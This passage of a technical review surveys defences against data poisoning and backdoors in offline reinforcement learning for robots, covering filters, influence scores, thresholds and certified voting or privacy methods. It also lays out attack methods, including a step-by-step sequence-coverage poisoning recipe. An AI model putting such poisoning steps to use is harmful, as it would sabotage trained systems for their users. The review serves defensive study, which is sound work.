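where E_ref and E_suspect are averages over the two sets. The last term offsets the penalty for giving high outputs to good records in the suspect set. In the ideal case, *d* equals η × *p*_good/*p*, which is the probability that a record is good. For poison, η would be the clean share of the data, which the defender doesn't know. Testing the discriminator on trajectories kept out of its training would help to reveal memorisation.

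Weighting each suspect record by 1/(1 − *d*), with *d* limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, would not remove much poison. The weights range from about 1.1 to 10, so even the most suspicious record keeps a ninth of the weight of the least suspicious one.

The relative sizes of the trusted and suspect sets also matter. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that a severe imbalance between expert and supplementary data can bias a discriminator's decision boundary. Pandian and Baheri draw balanced batches, but this repeats the few reference samples more often and may make them easier to memorise.

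### Choosing references for mixed-quality data

A reference set for mixed-quality data should include trajectories from every behaviour policy, in roughly the same proportions as the suspect dataset, as well as unpoisoned falls and slow runs. Otherwise the discriminator can learn to treat failure itself as suspicious, which is the same problem as filtering by return. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) similarly points out that weighting by resemblance to expert data wastes good demonstrations that differ from the expert's.

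A small random sample may miss unusual behaviour. If 2% of clean trajectories contain a certain kind of stumble, a sample of 50 references has a 36% chance of containing no examples of it, and a sample of 150 has about a 5% chance. A user who knows which policy recorded each trajectory can sample each group separately and train a discriminator for each, so that skill differences between groups don't affect the weights.

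Pandian and Baheri suggest taking references from commissioning or supervised operation of the machine. For a simulated robot, the user can run several policies and record fresh data. Normal-looking trajectories picked from the suspect dataset are risky references. If they contain the same share of poison as the rest, the ideal ratio is 1 for every record, poisoned or not.

The reference data also needs to come from a robot that matches the one in the suspect data. In *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Abolfazli, Palmer and Kudenko (2022) value transitions by how closely they resemble a small target dataset. When they changed the friction or torso mass of Hopper and Walker2D, selecting data this way improved performance on the changed robots. A poison filter that used this method could flag clean records from a slightly different robot as suspicious.

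The reference data can also include trusted examples of bad behaviour. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) describes an adaptation of Xu and colleagues' method that trains one discriminator on good references and another on undesirable ones, then subtracts the second output from the first. A defender who has examples of a known attack could use them as the undesirable set. Using ordinary failures instead would again penalise poor skill.

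Trusted data can also support checks that depend less on skill level. A dynamics model can be trained on the reference set to predict each next state in the suspect trajectories, which avoids learning the trigger from the suspect data. An expert and a beginner using the same robot are subject to the same physics, so the mix of skill levels matters less, but the reference set still needs to cover the states and actions being checked. None of these studies tested this approach against a backdoor.

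### Why a trajectory's weight can miss the trigger

A discriminator learns whatever difference reduces its training loss most, and a rare trigger reduces it very little. Suppose 1% of suspect trajectories contain a trigger and the suspect and reference sets are otherwise identical. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every trajectory has a total loss of 1.386. Learning to recognise the trigger perfectly would lower this by about 0.007, or half a percent. A clear difference in skill between the two sets could reduce the loss almost to zero.

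The size of a trajectory makes the trigger harder to learn. A 1,000-step Walker2D trajectory contains 24,000 numbers even without separate next states. Pandian and Baheri use a small network with two hidden layers and do not explain how they convert a trajectory into its input. If the input is an average over steps, a trigger on 20 steps barely changes it. Abolfazli and colleagues' method could also dilute a trigger, since it compares the distribution of a whole batch of transitions with that of the target data.

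BAFFLE, by contrast, scatters poison across nearly every trajectory, so no choice of trajectory weights can separate the poisoned steps from the clean ones.

A discriminator that scores single transitions suits BAFFLE better. The ideal ratio would be near zero for a poisoned transition and about 1.11 for a clean one. In-distribution triggers would still be hard to detect. If the trigger situation occurs once in 10,000 clean steps, ten reference trajectories contain about one example of how a clean policy responds to it.

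### Scoring records by their influence on performance

Influence functions use trusted information in another way. They estimate how a trained policy's performance would change if one record counted slightly more in training:

influence(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here ℓ(*z*) is the training loss on record *z*, *f* is the measure of performance, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The gradients are with respect to the policy's parameters. If higher *f* is better, a negative influence means the record hurts performance. The formula avoids retraining the policy for every record. *TUCO* (2026), which applies influence functions to simulated robot demonstrations, notes that the formula gives a local estimate and requires a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible *H*.

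Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, used this to rank robot demonstrations. They cloned a policy, ran it and gave each run τ a return *R*(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. A demonstration ξ's score, for *m* runs of *H*_τ steps each, is

score(ξ) = (1/*m*) Σ_τ [*R*(τ)/*H*_τ] × Σ influence of ξ's steps on the actions in τ

A demonstration scores well if training on it made the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. *ATHENA* (2026) applies the same principle to large models that control robots from camera images and written instructions.

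One of CUPID's tests involves something like an accidental backdoor. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book was lying on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulling appeared more often with a white background. The background was always white during testing, and the policy often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have. It succeeded in 44% of 25 runs. After CUPID removed half the demonstrations, a retrained policy succeeded in 84%.

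The test runs exposed the problem because they included the white background. They would not include a hidden trigger, so the influence scores would measure only how poisoned records affect normal behaviour, and attackers try to keep that effect small. BAFFLE reduced performance without the trigger by 3.4% on average. A drop that small could be hard to detect with 25 runs, since a success rate based on that many can have a standard error of ten percentage points.

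If poisoned demonstrations have almost no effect on normal behaviour, a user who keeps only the most helpful third may still discard them by accident. The user would probably also discard clean demonstrations of rarely visited situations.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replaced test runs with a few trusted successful demonstrations. They scored each state-action pair by how closely its effect on the policy resembled that of the most similar trusted pair:

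score(*s*, *a*) = max over trusted (*s′*, *a′*) of *g*(*s′*, *a′*) · *g*(*s*, *a*)

where *g* is the gradient of the log-probability of the recorded action, scaled to length 1. They then averaged the scores over each trajectory and kept the trajectories with the highest averages.

Lee and colleagues' simulated dataset had 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in a bin. After filtering with ten trusted successes, 99.4% of the retained state-action pairs came from successful attempts, compared with 55.4% in the full dataset. For a real robot grasping a banana, filtering raised the share from 58.7% to 83.6%. Both times, they kept as many trajectories as there were successes, a number that a defender looking for poison wouldn't know.

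As with outlier scores, averaging over a whole trajectory can hide a brief trigger. But in Lee and colleagues' tests, choosing whole trajectories produced policies with better normal performance than choosing single pairs, which selected too many similar moments, such as grasping.

Khaddaj and colleagues' method needs no triggered test runs, because poisoned examples contain the trigger and can be used to detect one another. However, it requires far more training runs.

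Influence scores may be more useful after an attack. In another of CUPID's tests, every run failed because a change in a bin's weight made sliding it unreliable. Agia and colleagues traced the failures to demonstrations of sliding, and retraining on the selected data raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. If someone recorded a robot failing with the trigger present, the same method might identify the demonstrations that taught it to fail, but a defender inspecting a new dataset has no such recording.

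## Choosing the threshold and training on what remains

Any filter that scores records requires the user to choose a threshold, and some poison will usually get past it. Precision and recall determine how much is left. Whether the attack still works depends on how much poison it needs and how the user trains the final policy.

### How much poison a filter leaves

Suppose a share *e* of the records is poisoned. A filter with recall *R* catches *eR* of the dataset's poison and misses *e*(1 − *R*). The poisoned records it catches make up a fraction *P*, its precision, of everything it flags, so it deletes *eR*/*P* of the dataset in total. Dividing the missed poison by the data that remain gives

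remaining rate = *e*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *eR*/*P*)

The table applies this to the average precision and recall that Gong and colleagues reported for spectral signatures with 10% of transitions poisoned. The results are approximate because a rate calculated from averages differs from the average of nine separate rates. The Walker2D averages also include the inconsistent figures described earlier.

| Task | Precision | Recall | Share of dataset deleted | Remaining poisoning rate |
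|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.3% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Half-Cheetah | 6.9% | 7.1% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Walker2D | 19.0% | 30.5% | 16.1% | 8.3% |

On Half-Cheetah, filtering slightly raised the dataset's poisoning rate. The full dataset was 10% poisoned but the deleted records were only 6.9% poisoned, so the remaining records were more than 10% poisoned. Filtering lowers the rate only if its precision, the share of deleted records that are poisoned, is higher than the original poisoning rate.

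Once precision reaches that level, recall matters more. With activation clustering on Walker2D, the CQL run has 70% recall, which leaves a poisoning rate of about 3.2%. The IQL run leaves no poison but deletes about 178,000 clean transitions from a dataset of a million. A user worried about backdoors would prefer the IQL run, despite its lower F1 score.

Large reductions in the poisoning rate require very high recall. With a precision of 50%, cutting the rate from 10% to 5% requires a recall of about 56%, cutting it to 1% requires about 92%, and cutting it to 0.1% requires about 99%.

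### Setting a threshold without knowing the rate

The simplest rule is a fixed budget, such as deleting the 12% of records with the highest scores. This suits a poisoning rate near 10%. If the true rate is 1%, the user deletes clean records that make up at least 11% of the dataset. If the true rate is 20% in a dataset of one million records, even a perfect ranking leaves 80,000 poisoned records among the remaining 880,000, a rate of 9.1%.

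A user could instead look for a gap between clean and poisoned scores. This assumes that the poison is common enough to form a visible group. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and poisoned scores follow the same distribution shifted up by four standard deviations. With 10% poison, a histogram has a second hump. With 1%, the clean scores' tail hides the hump and the curve keeps falling, but a threshold three standard deviations above the clean mean would still catch 84% of the poison with a precision of 86%. A good threshold can therefore exist even when the histogram shows no gap. In mixed-quality data, two behaviour policies may produce a gap even when nothing is poisoned.

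Users can choose the threshold by planting test triggers, which give them some poison with known labels. They copy some records, add a trigger, a bad action and a good reward to each copy, run the filter, and set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all the copies. They then delete the copies before training the final policy. If a filter catches all of 300 planted records, the user can be about 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of records like them, but the attacker's records may be quite different. For filters that use activations, the user also has to plant enough copies for the test policy to learn the backdoor, since a trigger the policy hasn't learned has little effect on the activations.

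Planted triggers are most useful for showing that a filter doesn't work. For example, a user who had planted a white patch in the Carla-Lane data would have known to ignore the clustering results from BCQ.

Repeated rounds of filtering and retraining can help if each round removes poison that the last one missed. If every round deletes 12% of the remaining data, and the deleted data is poisoned at 1.9 times the current rate, five rounds would lower the poisoning rate from 10% to 5.2% and remove 47% of the dataset. The 1.9 figure is roughly the advantage over chance that spectral signatures had on Walker2D. Real results would probably be worse, because the records that survive the first round are the hardest for the filter to recognise, and rarer poison has to shift the activations further before spectral signatures can detect it.

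Gong and colleagues' spectral test used only a fixed budget. The arguments for score gaps, planted triggers and repeated rounds rest on calculations like these, and no comparable experiment on a poisoned robot dataset supports them.

### How little poison is enough

Gong and colleagues poisoned 10% to 40% of transitions, and Zhao's CS-GBA poisoned 5%. A filter that cuts BAFFLE's poisoning rate from 10% to 8.3% therefore leaves more poison than CS-GBA needs. Of the clustering runs on Walker2D that missed some poison, the best would leave about 3%, or 30,000 transitions, and neither set of results shows whether that is enough for an attack to work.

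Image classifiers can learn a backdoor from much less poisoned data. Qi and colleagues needed only 150 mislabelled images, 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, to plant a backdoor that worked up to 89% of the time. A policy might need more examples, because it has to connect the trigger with harmful actions across many states. The 3% that a filter misses also differs from an unfiltered 3% attack. If the filter missed those records because they closely resemble clean ones, the policy may have trouble recognising their trigger too.

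Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that very small amounts of poison can matter. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they altered 1% of the data and cut average reward by 83% to 90%. Their attack removes rare behaviour from the dataset and uses no trigger.

1. The attacker groups similar state-action pairs with k-means. On Walker2D, eight groups worked best.
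2. They label each step in a short sequence with its group and merge repeats. A five-step sequence labelled 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 becomes the pattern 3, 7.
3. They find the sequences with the rarest patterns.
4. They make small changes to the states and actions in those sequences so that each one turns into a common pattern.

The argument for this uses a coverage number like the *C*\* in Kumar and colleagues' analysis. If every action is at most *C* times as frequent under the trained policy as in the data at each step, a sequence of *l* steps can be up to *C*^*l* times as frequent, which is 32 times for *C* = 2 and five steps. Zhou and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of sequences can greatly increase the upper bound on errors in estimated values. The experiments are stronger evidence than this theory, because the bound is a worst case and their definition of coverage counts only sequences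 that appear in the data. Completely removing a rare sequence could therefore lower the coverage number instead of raising it.

The next table gives the percentage of reward lost, averaged over CQL, BEAR, BCQ and behavioural cloning. In the "features" columns, the attacker groups the data using features from a policy trained on the clean dataset.

| Task | 1% altered, raw data | 1% altered, features | 5% altered, raw data | 5% altered, features |
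|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 87% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| Hopper | 89% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| Half-Cheetah | 86% | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| Carla-Lane | 68% | 85% | 82% | 88% |
| Average | 83% | 90% | 89% | 93% |

These losses are surprisingly large, given that BAFFLE altered ten times as much data and barely reduced performance when its trigger was absent. BAFFLE's trigger and random choice of records could explain some of the difference. But Zhou and colleagues used only one random seed per simulator, so the results need repeating.

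Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who could access only part of the data. An attacker with access to 1% of Walker2D's records still cut CQL's return from 3,132 to 952. It is unclear how many records that attacker changed. If the 1% poisoning rate refers to the accessible part, the attacker changed about 100 transitions in a million, which would be a surprisingly large effect for so few changes.

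When 5% of the data was altered, the anomaly detector GradCon had an average F1 score of 12.5%, with 7.8% precision and 24.8% recall. If these figures are accurate, removing everything it flagged would lower the poisoning rate only to about 4.5%. The figures are hard to interpret, though, because the paper lists almost the same precision and recall for clean data without explaining what counts as a correct detection there.

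Checking whether the recorded movements are physically possible might work better. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker change each reading by up to 5% of the largest value in the state, rather than 5% of the reading itself. If the largest value is a Walker2D joint turning at 8 radians per second, the attacker can change any recorded joint angle by up to 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees. A real joint would have to turn at 50 radians per second to move that far in one step.

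This attack harms ordinary performance, so anyone who tests the policy in a simulator will notice it. It doesn't show that a 1% backdoor would work. Zhou and colleagues also tried deleting the rare sequences as an alternative attack, which did less damage than rewriting them. This still suggests a risk for filters, because an outlier filter with low precision would delete rare clean sequences in much the same way.

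### Training many policies and taking a vote

Some training methods limit the effect of poison without finding it. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits the dataset into separate parts, trains a policy on each part and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents, such as the sum of its pixel values, so editing one trajectory can't move any of the others to a different part.

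Adding or removing a trajectory changes one part of the dataset, and so at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory can change two, because the new version may belong to a different part. Wu and colleagues therefore count a replacement as two changes. If *K* changes flip *K* votes from the leading action to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 2*K*, which means the action is certain to stay the same when

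votes for the leading action − votes for the runner-up > 2*K*

Suppose 35 of 50 policies choose "up", ten choose "stay" and five choose "down". "Up" leads by 25 votes, so no attacker can change the action with 12 additions or removals, or with six replacements. Even a unanimous vote of 50 withstands at most 25 changes, however large the dataset is.

Wu and colleagues certify that the policy would choose the same action in a particular state with or without the poison. They also certify a minimum total reward, which they find by searching every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. That search requires a deterministic environment and grows quickly with the length of the run, so they limited it to 400 steps in the Atari game Freeway and 75 in Breakout. COPA also needs a discrete set of actions, which excludes Walker2D's continuous torques.

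Pooling votes over several recent steps can widen the winning action's lead when the right action rarely changes. In Freeway, this improved the certificates and slightly raised the ordinary score. But with 50 policies trained by DQN, a standard Q-learning method, pooling votes over four steps lowered the average Breakout score from 60.3 to 15.0. In Highway, a driving task, it lowered the score from 29.1 to 13.4.

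Splitting the data can hurt performance when good behaviour is rare. In the AntMaze dataset with about 12 successful episodes, at most 12 of 50 policies would be trained on a successful episode, and the others could easily outvote them even without any poison.

### Limiting the influence of each record

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses differential privacy, a technique designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether any one person's data were in the training set. It also limits how much an attacker can achieve by changing a few records. At each training step, the method caps the size of the update and adds random noise. To protect against altered trajectories, it caps each trajectory's total contribution separately. It trains 50 policies this way.

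Suppose an attacker changes *r* records. Differential privacy guarantees that the probability of any given training outcome rises by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and ε grows with *r*. If returns lie between 0 and *b*, it follows that

expected return with poison ≥ e^(−ε) × (expected return without poison − *b*δ)

When δ is negligible, the policy keeps at least half its return as long as ε is at most about 0.69. This certificate works with continuous actions and random environments. The method can also certify individual actions by comparing how often the 50 policies choose each one, but only when the actions are discrete.

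The noise lowers normal performance. On Half-Cheetah, IQL scored 96.5 without noise and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels 1, 2 and 3. The next table gives the Atari results for DQN. The tolerated numbers are how many changes can be made without altering the chosen action, averaged over the steps of a game. Each dataset has two million transitions, with 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout.

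| Game | Method | Clean return lost | Trajectories tolerated | Transitions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 18% | 10.1 (1.0%) | not certified |
| Freeway | Privacy, noise 1 | 16% | 32.6 (3.3%) | 128 (0.006%) |
| Freeway | Privacy, noise 3 | 20% | 102.4 (10.5%) | 160 (0.008%) |
| Breakout | COPA | 15% | 6.6 (0.2%) | not certified |
| Breakout | Privacy, noise 1 | 5% | 3.2 (0.09%) | 3.4 (0.0002%) |
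| Breakout | Privacy, noise 2 | 30% | 16.9 (0.5%) | 17.7 (0.0009%) |

The loss in return also depends on the algorithm. At noise level 2 on Breakout, C51, which predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average, lost 74% of its clean return.

### How the guarantees compare with real attacks

A 5% attack on Freeway would alter 49 trajectories, and a 10% attack would alter 98. The privacy method's average at noise level 3 is just above 98. But some steps must fall below that average, and an attacker may need to change the action at only a few of them. On Breakout, a 5% attack would alter 182 trajectories, more than ten times the highest average for that game in the table.

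Neither method guarantees protection against poison scattered across the dataset. An attack on 5% of transitions would alter 100,000 records, over 600 times the 160 tolerated on Freeway. The trajectory certificates don't help, because such poison reaches nearly every trajectory and all 50 parts of a dataset split by COPA.

The certificates for total return are looser. *Multi-level Certified Defense* reports that Freeway's return would fall by no more than half with 7.17% of trajectories (about 70) poisoned. For Breakout, the figure is 2.05% (about 75). The paper compares the Freeway result with 0.008% for COPA, but 0.008% of Freeway's 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The COPA figure probably comes from a much larger dataset, so the difference between the methods is hard to judge. The paper also reports that, on the same measure of return, the number of tolerated transitions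 is about ten times the number of tolerated trajectories. On Freeway, that would be roughly 700 of two million transitions, or 0.035%.

A guarantee about return in the ordinary game doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the trigger never appears there. The action certificates apply to any state, including one with a trigger, but the user has to know the trigger to check that state.

Filtering first could shrink some attacks to a size that a certificate covers. If an attacker poisons 98 Freeway trajectories and a filter catches 70% of them, about 29 remain, slightly below the average of 32.6 tolerated at noise level 1. The user would need good evidence of the filter's recall to rely on this.

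The choice of filter also affects the guarantee. If a filter checks each trajectory on its own, for example against a torque limit or a known reward formula, one altered trajectory still counts as at most one change to the training data. But when a filter learns from the whole dataset, altering one trajectory can shift a percentile or change the trained network, which can change the filter's decisions about many clean trajectories. One altered trajectory could then count as dozens of changes to the training data, and a certificate calculated after filtering would not account for them.
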